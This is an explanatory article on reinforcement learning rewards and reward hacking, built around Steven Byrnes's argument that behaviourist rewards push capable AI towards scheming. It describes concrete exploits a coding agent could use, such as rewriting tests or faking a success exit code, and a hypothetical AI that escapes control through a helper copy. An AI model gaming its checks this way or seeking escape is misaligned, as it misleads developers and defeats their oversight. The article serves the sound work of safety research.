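# Rewards based on behaviour or outcomes, and why reinforcement learning favours policies that maximise them

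## Reinforcement learning and rewards based on behaviour or outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, without being shown the right moves. The program acts, a scoring procedure returns a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In the 2010s, reinforcement learning produced programs that played Atari video games and Go at superhuman level. Developers now also use it in the later stages of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

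In reinforcement learning, the score, or reward, nearly always depends on what the program did or what happened as a result, not on why the program did it. In 2025 Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and an AI safety research fellow at Astera, based an argument on this omission. He claimed that if rewards of this kind ever produce very capable systems, those systems will want to escape their developers' control. An AI agent that writes code and earns its reward by passing tests can illustrate most of the terms needed to follow his argument.

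### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose a developer wants an agent that fixes bugs. The agent receives a description of the bug and a folder of files, which it can read, edit and run. When it finishes, a set of unit tests runs. Each test calls part of the code with a known input and checks the output. The agent gets a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a scoring procedure of this sort in under thirty lines of Python. The code copies the agent's program and the tests into a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1.0 if the test software exits with the success code. Any other result, including a timeout, returns 0.0. Research set-ups are larger but similar. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), each task pairs a programming contest problem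 with at most ten checks on the program's output. The researchers train on 1,461 such tasks, hold back 163 more, and add a score for the format of the model's reasoning to the test result.

The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. Textbooks write it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In the example, the policy is a neural network, s is the bug report plus the current condition of the files, and a might be an edit or a command. An *episode* is one bounded stretch of scored activity, which here runs from the agent's first look at the bug report to the final test run. The *reward function* is the procedure that turns information about that activity into a number.

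Many tasks pay out rewards along the way, so the quantity that matters over an episode is their sum, the return:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

The coding agent receives nothing until the last step, which makes its return simply 0 or 1. A *value function* estimates the return still to come from a given state:

V(s) = E[G | s]

With a pass-or-fail reward, this expectation is the probability that the tests will pass from here. It might be 0.3 when the agent opens the files, rise to 0.8 once it finds the faulty line, and drop to nearly zero if it deletes something the tests need. The reward function is fixed code that runs at the end, whereas the agent has to learn the value function from past episodes, and its estimates can be wrong.

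The difference between the reward function and the value function starts to matter once an agent plans. In *model-based planning*, the agent predicts the results of several courses of action before trying any of them. It might compare rewriting the date parser with patching the one line that calls it. The agent can't use the reward function to choose between these predictions, because nothing has happened yet. In the agents Byrnes discusses in *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), the planner uses the learned value function instead. The agent receives the reward only after carrying out its plan, and the reward then corrects the value function for future planning.

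Not every coding agent is trained with a value function, also called a critic. *CodeMidas* (2026), which trains coding agents on tests that its own pipeline writes, cites an earlier system, CodeRL, that combined test results with a learned critic. CodeMidas uses GRPO, a training algorithm that needs no critic because it compares several attempts at the same task with one another. In both designs, the reward is a signal that changes the policy. Whether the trained policy *wants* reward is a separate question, and Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people too easily confuse the two.

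### The intended goal and the proxy reward

The developer in the example wants working software, but the reward function measures whether some tests pass. Working software is the *intended goal*, and the test result is the *proxy reward*, a measurable substitute for the goal during training.

A reward is often a proxy for another proxy. A score of 1 for success and 0 for failure gives a learner very little information while it still fails nearly every time, so designers commonly reward partial progress instead. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) describes how designers find these substitute rewards through manual, ad hoc trial and error. For the coding agent, the obvious substitute is the fraction of tests passed. This makes learning easier, but it also gives a reward of 0.9 to a program that passes nine of ten tests and fails the one the user cared about.

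Tests can reject correct programs and accept incorrect ones. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, calls these errors false negatives and false positives. Neither is unusual. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark that draws its problems from real software projects, has accepted incorrect patches, according to work that *CodeMidas* cites.

*Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, means getting a high proxy reward in a way that fails the intended goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early account of the problem, in which the designer's written objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but perverts the designer's intent. Its example is an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess. The robot could earn this reward by cleaning, but also by switching off its own vision or covering the mess with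 something opaque.

The coding agent can also earn reward without writing correct code. If it can edit the test files, it can replace each test with one that always returns "true". The textbook's scoring procedure checks only the exit code of the test software, so a submission that ends the process early with the code for success would receive full reward before any check had run. Similar hacks do occur in training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* reports that its researchers read 400 submissions flagged by their criterion and judged all of them to be genuine hacks. Half used the exit code, and half used a configuration file that the test software loads.

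Designers can close such loopholes one at a time. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long coding projects, runs the agent's program under a user account that cannot write to the reward file or read the expected answers. It gives a reward of zero if the tests fail to run, and for some tasks it grades on altered versions of public tests, so memorised outputs are useless.

Usage of the term "reward hacking" varies. *The Verification Horizon* treats it as a special case of the false positive in which the agent actively exploits a leak, and distinguishes it from errors that pass because the tests were too limited. The distinction is sensible, but the reward function cannot make it. For example, one agent might write a program that crashes on empty input because it overlooked that case, while another might write an identical program because it noticed that no test covered the case and chose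 not to handle it. Both agents receive the same reward because their programs are the same.

### Behaviourist rewards

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (July 2025), Byrnes calls a reward behaviourist if it "depends only on externally-visible actions, behaviors, and/or the state of the world." The name alludes to behaviourism, a school of psychology from the early and middle twentieth century. He describes it, in what he admits is a caricature, as refusing to discuss thoughts and feelings and studying only outward behaviour. He classes almost every reward function in the literature on reinforcement learning and language models as behaviourist.

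His definition is in words, but it goes easily into symbols. A behaviourist reward has the form R(s, a), a function of the state of the world and the agent's action. A more general reward has the form R(s, a, h), where h is the agent's internal state: its beliefs, its plans, the activations of its network. The behaviourist rewards are the ones for which the third argument makes no difference:

R(s, a, h) = R(s, a, h′) for every s, a, h and h′

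Under this condition, the agent's internal state affects the score only by determining what the agent does. The "state of the world", s, has to mean the world outside the agent's own workings, because the agent's activations are stored on a chip that is itself part of the world. Written reasoning is a borderline case. When a language model writes out its thoughts before answering, the text is output that a grader can read, so a reward that scores it is still behaviourist under a literal reading of the definition.

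A reward of the form R(s, a) can leave open which goal an agent learns. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recounts a well-known experiment in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. As long as the coin stayed there, running right and seeking the coin produced the same movements and the same reward, so the reward could not favour one over the other.

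Better tests don't remove this limitation. A stricter test can expose a program that hard-codes its answers, because the hard-coding is in the program itself. But if two agents submit the same correct program, one to give the user working code and the other because it has worked out what the tests check, both get the same result on any test. Training can distinguish them only if they act differently in some other episode and receive different rewards for it.

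Some rewards do depend on h. The standard example is a curiosity reward, which an agent receives for encountering something it failed to predict, so the same event produces a larger reward for an agent that did not predict it.

### Two traditions of reward

Byrnes distinguishes two traditions in the design of reward functions, and his argument covers both. The older one comes from game-playing agents. The designer picks an outcome, such as the score in a video game, a win at Go, a finished race or passed tests, and writes a reward for it. The designer hopes that a wise choice of outcome will produce a well-behaved agent.

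The other tradition, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developed around language models. People rate or compare a model's answers. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. The formula for the reward includes no outcome. Developers hope that enough accurately labelled examples of good and bad behaviour will teach the reward model the difference.

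Coding research uses both kinds of reward, sometimes together. *CodeMidas* takes its reward from running tests, with no learned judge. Among the systems the paper compares it with, SWE-Shepherd scores an agent's individual actions with a trained reward model, Agentic Rubrics checks a patch against written criteria without running it, and R2E-Gym combines learned judges with executed tests.

The label "behaviourist" fits both outcome rewards and learned judges, although the former score the world and the latter score text. In terms of the reward function R(s, a), the difference is small. An outcome reward depends mainly on s, the state the agent left things in. A learned judge's score depends mainly on a, the text the model produced, with the user's question as part of s. For a language model, producing text is acting. The judge receives that text and returns a number, but it never receives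 the activations that produced the text. It has activations of its own, and may have learned subtle features of honest writing, which would let it reward sentences that read as sincere.

Rewards that mix the two traditions also belong to this class. In an earlier and longer treatment, *Self-dialogue* (February 2025), Byrnes imagines an AI running a company by email. Each time it sends a message, the developers may pause it, read the message and assign a grade based on both results (the company seems to be making money) and conduct (the AI seems to be obeying the law). Byrnes writes "seems" because the graders can judge only what they observe from the outside.

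### The two claims

*Self-dialogue* is also where the argument began. Byrnes had strong intuitions on both sides and was stuck, so he wrote a debate with himself, as an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist first argues that a capable AI would want to seize the source of its reward, much as a person who gets a cookie from a machine whenever a wispy cloud passes would rather break into the machine than watch the sky. The optimist persuades him to give up the sweeping version of this claim, and they reach a view that differs from both starting positions.

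The pessimist's closing outline has four steps. First, behaviourist rewards lead to motivations about behaviour. Second, graders inevitably make mistakes, so the AI becomes motivated to do whatever will actually score well. Byrnes calls this "playing the training game", a phrase he borrows from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. Third, that motivation makes it attractive to get a helper AI onto the internet, where the helper can copy itself, gather power and eventually assist the original. Fourth, the AI will therefore want to do this, given the opportunity.

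In the July post, Byrnes argues from two claims. First, reinforcement learning tends to produce policies that score highly on whatever the reward function measures. Second, an outside ally, such as an escaped copy of the AI with money and computing power, would raise the score under almost any reward function. He concludes that behaviourist rewards lead to *scheming*, which he defines as appearing cooperative while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm. By this definition, an AI that behaves well all its life because it never finds such a chance is still a schemer.

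One claim describes what training algorithms do. The other is about which strategies would work in the world, and it could be true even if no training run ever produced an agent that used them. Byrnes acknowledges this and calls the argument "not airtight", because reinforcement learning does not generally find the best possible policy and a given run may miss a given strategy.

His argument is mainly about what he calls brain-like AGI, a system not yet invented that would use learning methods similar to the brain's to match human feats such as developing new technology. He expects it to be a form of model-based reinforcement learning with a learned value function, like the planners described above. He thinks the argument applies equally well to future language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than from the earlier training stage, in which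 a model learns to predict text. He thought the language models of mid-2025 did not meet that condition, and he left open whether later ones would.

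## How training favours high-scoring policies

A training algorithm starts with one network, runs it for a batch of episodes, makes a small change to its parameters, and repeats this thousands of times. Byrnes's first claim, that this process tends to produce policies with high scores, depends on what each small change does. Reinforcement learning on language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions. The brain-like systems that Byrnes chiefly has in mind would learn less directly, through a value function that a planner uses. Both methods favour strategies that score well, but they differ in which strategies they can find.

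### The policy-gradient update

Write θ for the parameters of the policy network, τ for a complete episode, and P(τ) for the probability that the current policy produces that episode. The expected return is an average over all possible episodes:

J(θ) = Σ P(τ) G(τ)

To increase J, the algorithm needs its gradient, ∇J, which is the direction of change in θ that raises J fastest. Only P(τ) depends on θ, so ∇J = Σ G(τ) ∇P(τ). This sum runs over more episodes than anyone could list, but a piece of elementary calculus makes it manageable. The derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P, so ∇P = P ∇log P, and therefore

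∇J = Σ P(τ) G(τ) ∇log P(τ) = E[G ∇log P(τ)]

The right-hand side is an average over episodes that the agent itself produces, so a program can estimate it by running the agent. It doesn't need a model of the world either. The probability of an episode is a product of the agent's choices and the world's responses. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the world's part of the sum drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on θ. This leaves

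∇J = E[G Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

where the inner sum runs over the steps of the episode. Each term ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action aₜ more likely in the state sₜ.

The simplest algorithm that uses this formula is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. It samples episodes, computes their returns, and adjusts the parameters to make the actions in each episode more likely, in proportion to the return. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as supervised learning in which the agent's actions serve as the labels, weighted by how well they turned out.

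In practice, programmers subtract a baseline b from the return, usually an estimate of the average return from that state:

θ ← θ + α (G − b) Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here α is the step size. G − b estimates the *advantage*, which is positive for behaviour that did better than the policy's average and negative for behaviour that did worse. If the coding agent passes its tests 30% of the time, a successful run has an advantage of 0.7 and a failed run has an advantage of −0.3. The update makes the actions in the successful run more likely and those in the failed run less likely, in proportion to these numbers. GRPO, the algorithm behind CodeMidas, uses the average score of several attempts at the same task as its baseline. If all the attempts fail, each score equals the average and the agent learns nothing from that task.

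Subtracting a baseline b leaves the expected update unchanged and only makes individual updates less noisy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against reading it as an extra penalty on mediocre behaviour. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a one-line proof that the expected update stays the same. Averaged over the agent's own choices, ∇log π is the gradient of the total probability of all actions. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and multiplying it by b still gives zero.

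The return is the only number that the scoring procedure contributes to this update. A passing run gets the same multiplier whether the agent repaired the date parser or rewrote the tests. The update also makes every action in a successful episode more likely, including useless ones such as opening an irrelevant file. Over many episodes, useless actions appear about as often in failed runs as in successful ones, so the increases and decreases in their probability roughly cancel, while actions that reliably accompany high scores keep becoming more likely.

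### Competition between strategies

To see where many such updates lead, it helps to ignore individual actions and treat the policy as a mixture of strategies. Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent uses strategy i in an episode, rᵢ the expected reward of that strategy, and r̄ = Σ pⱼrⱼ the average reward. Evolutionary game theory, which studies how the shares of competing types in a population change over time, has a standard model for this situation, the *replicator equation*:

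dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

A strategy with above-average reward gains share at a rate proportional to its lead over the average and to its current share. For any two strategies, the equation implies that the logarithm of the ratio pᵢ/pⱼ changes at the constant rate rᵢ − rⱼ, so even a small difference in reward changes the ratio exponentially over time.

Whether a training algorithm follows the replicator equation depends on its update rule. Suppose the policy stores an adjustable number yᵢ, called a logit, for each strategy and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax formula, pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σ exp(yⱼ). If each logit changes at the rate rᵢ − r̄, the probabilities follow the replicator equation exactly. But the ordinary policy gradient changes each logit at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) identify this extra factor of pᵢ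 as the reason policy-gradient methods are slow to revive a strategy that has become rare. If the agent uses a strategy in one episode out of a hundred, that strategy's logit changes at only about a hundredth of the rate rᵢ − r̄.

The exponential-weights rule, also called Hedge, is the discrete-step algorithm that matches the replicator equation. At each step it multiplies the probability of every strategy by exp(ηrᵢ), where η is the step size, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The *natural* policy gradient also matches the equation in continuous time. It measures the size of a step by how far the policy's probabilities move, whereas the ordinary gradient uses how far the parameters move. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds the same form in an idealised version of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, in the limit of very small steps and with a critic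 whose estimates are exact.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that if the strategies stay fixed and training adjusts only their weights, even the ordinary policy gradient shrinks the weight of every strategy below the maximum reward to zero. They also prove that when two strategies share the maximum reward and one starts with more weight, its lead keeps growing, whereas the replicator equation would preserve the initial ratio between them. Under either rule, the reward doesn't distinguish between the two strategies, so the starting model determines which is more common.

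The same researchers tested the idea on a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They first trained it by imitation to play two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time. They then ran reinforcement learning on A questions only, with a reward for correct answers and none for the character's name. The model came to answer as Alice essentially every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. When they trained on B questions instead, the model came to answer as Bob.

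These figures are averages over five runs, and the pattern also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The reward didn't depend on the name "Alice", but the name became universal because it accompanied correct answers. The researchers had planted both characters at equal strength, so the experiment shows that training selects between existing strategies, but not how a new or very rare strategy gets started.

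### An honest strategy and an exploit

A small calculation separates these two stages. Suppose the coding agent has an honest strategy with probability 99% and an average reward of 0.8, because some bugs are too hard for it. It also has an exploit, such as rewriting the tests, with probability 1% and a reward of 1.0. Under the exponential update with step size 1, each step multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(1.0 − 0.8), or about 1.22. The odds start at 1 to 99, so the exploit draws level when

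exp(0.2 t) = 99, which gives t = ln 99 / 0.2 ≈ 23 steps

| Steps | Probability of the exploit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.802 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.814 |
| 20 | 36% | 0.871 |
| 23 | 50% | 0.900 |
| 30 | 80% | 0.961 |
| 46 | 99% | 0.998 |

A developer who watched only the average reward would see it rise smoothly from 0.80 to nearly 1.00. An agent that was becoming a better programmer could produce the same curve.

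The ordinary policy gradient takes longer because of the extra factor of pᵢ. With the same rewards and step size, and one logit for each strategy, the exploit needs about 270 steps to become as likely as the other strategy. The difference grows as the exploit's starting probability falls. If it starts at one in a million, the exponential update needs about 69 steps, whereas the ordinary gradient needs about 2.5 million. A real network shares its parameters between strategies, so these numbers don't predict how long real training takes, but they show how much the update rule can affect its speed.

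Hennes and colleagues show the same weakness in a simple game. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the learner wins if the choices match. Its opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time the opponent switches, a policy-gradient learner has made tails so improbable that it takes a long time to start choosing it often again. The exponential rule recovers quickly. Adding a third option that always loses makes the policy-gradient learner do much worse, and its losses relative to the best fixed choice then grow in proportion to the length of the game.

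These calculations all assume that every update uses the true expected reward of every strategy, including strategies the agent hasn't tried. In a real run, the agent learns only from the episodes it samples. If the exploit has a probability of one in a million and each step samples 1,000 episodes, the expected number of exploits per step is 0.001, and the first one appears after about 1,000 steps on average. Until then, the exploit's higher reward has no effect on training. A run that stops after 500 steps has a 61% chance of never sampling the exploit.

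Even when a rare exploit first appears, training barely reinforces it. In the two-logit model with a baseline of 0.8, one exploit in a batch of 1,000 raises the odds of the exploit by only about 0.04%. The bottleneck for rare strategies is therefore finding them. If the exploit has a probability of 1%, it appears about ten times in each batch, and training can start favouring it immediately.

### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

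When developers train language models with reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If p₀ is the starting policy and p the new one, training maximises

E[r] − β KL(p ‖ p₀), where KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p₀ᵢ)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far p has moved from p₀. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

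To find the best policy under this penalty, differentiate with respect to each pᵢ, with a multiplier λ to keep the sum of the probabilities at 1:

rᵢ − β (log(pᵢ / p₀ᵢ) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for pᵢ gives

pᵢ ∝ p₀ᵢ exp(rᵢ / β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out this derivation and describes the result as the starting policy tilted exponentially towards reward. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the penalised objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence from this optimum, so any other policy gives a lower total. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune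 language models largely rediscovered it.

In the coding example, the final odds of the exploit are exp(0.2/β) to 99. Its final probability is about 7% with β = 0.1 and above 99% with β = 0.02. The two strategies are equally likely when β is about 0.043, so a modest change in β can turn an occasional exploit into the agent's normal behaviour.

The table's values for β = 0.1 and for step 10 agree because the formulas are the same. Ten exponential steps of size 1 multiply each probability by exp(10r), and so does training to convergence with a penalty of 0.1. A drift penalty therefore acts rather like a limit on the amount of training. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) similarly connects the penalised optimum to a policy-gradient update whose learning rate is the reciprocal of the penalty.

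The starting probability matters as much as the penalty. With β = 0.02, the more common exploit took over, but an exploit that starts at one in a million ends at only about 2%. A strategy that starts at exactly zero stays there whatever its reward, because the formula only multiplies p₀.

The penalty doesn't distinguish exploits from useful strategies. If the second strategy were a better way of finding bugs, also with a probability of 1% and a reward of 1.0, the same β would hold it to the same 7%, and the average reward would remain near 0.81. Byrnes raises a related difficulty in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*. He thinks that limits on the strength of updates keep reinforcement learning from human feedback from ending in harmless nonsense, such as a model that outputs the word "bean" over and over. In his view, the same limits would stop a brain-like system from doing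 almost anything impressive. A system that has to acquire its abilities through reinforcement learning can't stay close to its starting point the way a language model can, because a language model already has most of its abilities when reinforcement learning begins.

### Values that a planner consults

In the systems Byrnes has in mind, reward changes behaviour by correcting the value function that the planner consults. The usual method of correction is *temporal-difference learning*. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it compares its old estimate with a slightly better-informed one:

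V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse things turned out than expected. Suppose the coding agent opens the project in a state it values at 0.3, then finds the faulty line and reaches a state it values at 0.8. No reward has arrived yet, but the error is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. With α = 0.1, the value of the first state rises to 0.35. When the tests later pass, the value of the second state is updated too. Over many episodes, value spreads backwards from the reward to the states that usually precede it.

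The same process can teach the agent to value an exploit. Suppose the agent initially values the state "the tests now always return true" at 0.5, because it has no experience of it. Each time it reaches that state and receives a reward of 1, the value moves a tenth of the way towards 1. After nine such episodes, the value exceeds 0.8. If the best honest plan, the repair, has a value of 0.8, the unchanged planner will now choose the exploit instead.

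A planner that always took the plan with the highest value would never make those nine attempts, since 0.5 is less than 0.8. In Byrnes's written debate with himself, the optimist argues more broadly that the agent makes plans to maximise its current value function, not the reward function, so it won't look for flaws in the reward function. The pessimist accepts this but argues that the agent will move towards a higher reward anyway.

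In Byrnes's account of the climb, an agent thinks X is the best available outcome and plans for it. Because the world is complicated, the agent ends up at X + ε, where ε is a random error. Sometimes the reward function scores X + ε higher than X. The value function then updates, and next time the agent plans for X + ε. This time it lands at X + ε + ε′, and it plans for that in future if the score is higher still. The climb comes from these updates to the value function between plans. Each plan may involve a good deal of foresight about the world, but none aims at a higher reward than the agent already expects.

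He gives the example of an AI whose reward function contains a neural network that responds to happy people. The AI finds that it likes watching films of happy people and starts making its own. While adjusting the settings in its editing software, it comes across a strange texture that makes the network respond far more strongly than any real film does. The AI now likes films with that texture and makes more of them, having found a flaw in the reward function without looking for one.

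This account assumes only errors, a reward function that ranks the results, and a value function that learns from the rewards. The outcome is similar to that of the policy gradient, in which behaviour varies randomly and reward determines which variations persist.

Unlike policy-gradient selection, planning can settle on a strategy the agent has never tried, because a value function rates predicted situations, including those the agent has never experienced. Byrnes considers this the most important difference between the learning system in the human brain and the reinforcement learning used in chatbots. A person can devise an unusual plan that succeeds at the first attempt, and Byrnes gives launching a coup as an example. In the coding example, training could not reinforce the one-in-a-million exploit until the policy happened to sample it. A planner that understands how the tests work and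 already values a passing result could find the exploit by reasoning in its first episode.

That advantage depends on what the value function has learned to rate highly. If it has learned to rate working code highly, the planner may predict that rewriting the tests would earn the reward and still give that plan a low rating.

### What "tends to" leaves open

The proof that the best strategy wins relies on strong assumptions: exact gradients, unlimited time, and a fixed list of strategies that each start with some weight. When Byrnes writes that training "tends to" produce high-scoring policies, "tends to" has to allow for whatever happens when these assumptions fail.

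Training may stop at a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves even though a better policy exists. Suppose the coding exploit takes two actions, rewriting the tests and disabling a check that compares them with the originals. The agent earns 0.8 on average if it does neither, 1.0 if it does both, and 0.5 if it does only one, because the run then fails more often. Suppose also that the policy chooses each action independently with a probability of 1%. Rewriting the tests then earns about 0.51 and leaving them unchanged earns about 0.80, so training makes rewriting rarer. The same holds for disabling the check. Training reinforces the exploit only if the probability of each action starts above 37.5%. If it starts lower, the average reward settles at 0.8, and further training of the same kind won't raise it.

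The same objection applies to the climb by small errors, since it continues only while some nearby result scores higher. Byrnes expects such paths of rising scores to be common for deception, because flattery shades gradually into manipulation, but other high-scoring strategies may score well only when carried out in full.

Limited exploration can also be deliberate. Byrnes points out that someone who doesn't want to become addicted to nicotine can choose never to smoke. Likewise, an agent that understands how its values change could avoid an experience that would give it new ones, and so stay below the highest reward it could reach. He doubts that this would protect an agent for long, because much of its learning would happen before it had that foresight, and it would have some of the experiences by accident.

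The starting model also matters because strategies improve with practice. The essay *Physics of RL* models competition between ways of reasoning during training. Its main example is whether the model thinks about how it is graded. The essay extends a replicator-like equation by giving each way of reasoning its own level of skill, which grows faster the more often the model uses it. A strategy that would eventually score highest can therefore lose to one that starts out more common and more skilled. The higher-scoring strategy can win if it starts out more skilled and its rival doesn't improve too quickly, or if it learns fast enough to catch up. The essay calls its assumptions possibly unrealistic and proposes experiments to check them. For example, it treats skill at one way of reasoning as entirely separate from skill at the other, although practising one would probably help with both.

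## When a higher score no longer means a better result

Successful training raises the proxy reward, but whether it also brings the agent closer to the intended goal depends on how the proxy and the goal are related across the policies that training can reach. A proxy can be accurate for most policies but inaccurate for the few that score highest on it, and training favours those few.

### The unhackability theorem

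Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They represent the intended goal as a second reward function, the *true reward*. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) for its expected return under the true reward. The two reward functions are *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

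J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two reward functions are *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may give equal scores to policies that differ in true reward, but it never gives the worse of two policies the higher score.

A constant proxy is unhackable because it gives every policy the same score. A proxy that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward is also unhackable, and is as good as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other unhackable proxies exist over the set of all stochastic policies, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. A stochastic policy chooses its actions with certain probabilities, as language models do.

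Suppose the coding agent chooses once among three submissions, and a thorough fix gets the same test results as a patch that handles only the reported case.

| Submission | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough fix | 1 | 1 |
| Patch for the reported case | 0.6 | 1 |
| No fix | 0 | 0 |

If the agent must always make the same choice, only three policies exist, and the proxy never ranks a worse one above a better one. It can do so when the agent is allowed to choose at random. A policy that submits the thorough fix 90% of the time and nothing otherwise earns 0.9 on both measures. The proxy ranks it below a policy that always submits the patch, which earns a proxy reward of 1 but a true reward of 0.6.

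Better tests don't remove the problem unless they score the patch exactly right. Suppose they gave the patch 0.8, which puts the three submissions in the correct order. Always submitting the patch would then earn a proxy reward of 0.8 and a true reward of 0.6, while submitting the thorough fix 70% of the time and no fix 30% of the time would earn 0.7 on both. The proxy would still rank these two policies in the wrong order. With the other two scores fixed at 1 and 0, only a score of 0.6 for the patch rules out such reversals.

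The cause is that both rewards are linear in the probabilities of the submissions. If p is the probability of the thorough fix and q the probability of the patch, the true reward in the table is p + 0.6q and the proxy reward is p + q. The effect of a given change in p and q on either reward therefore doesn't depend on where the agent starts. Raising q by 0.10, with 0.08 taken from the thorough fix and 0.02 from no fix, raises the proxy reward by 0.02 and lowers the true reward by 0.02. A smaller version of this step is possible from any policy that gives all three submissions some probability. Two linear functions avoid such conflicts only if they increase in the same direction, which makes them equivalent, or if one of them is constant.

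In longer episodes, the return isn't linear in the action probabilities, because these multiply from step to step. It is linear in the *visit counts* F(s, a), the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s (with later visits discounted, if the designer discounts later rewards):

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

Skalse and colleagues show that small changes to a policy can move its visit counts in every direction the environment allows, so the same conflict appears. Considering only policies whose proxy reward is close to the best possible, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still allow small moves in every direction.

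The proof fails for a finite set of policies because there are gaps between its members. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues prove the opposite result, that for any true reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. To find one, they gradually change the true reward until it would reverse the order of some pair of policies. Before the order reverses, the two policies must tie, and the reward function at that point can serve as the proxy. Deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, form a finite set in a finite environment. The table above is an example.

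A safe proxy can be hard to recognise. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If all three rooms matter equally, a designer can safely reward only the attic and the bedroom. Rewarding only the attic is unsafe, because cleaning it alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, rewarding each room equally is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, equal rewards are unsafe, because cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone.

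A proxy reward is hackable under this definition if it reverses the true reward's ranking of even one pair of policies, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which are often harmless. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They conclude that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

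### The overoptimisation curves

The theorem does not show how much the true result suffers as the proxy reward rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for the reward models used in learning from human feedback. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* model, in place of human judges. They used it to label the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

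They used two methods of optimisation. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

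Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. Both curves rise at first and later fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the optimised model is no better than the starting model. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL divergence at that point is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and bends downwards more gently.

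The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data both gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

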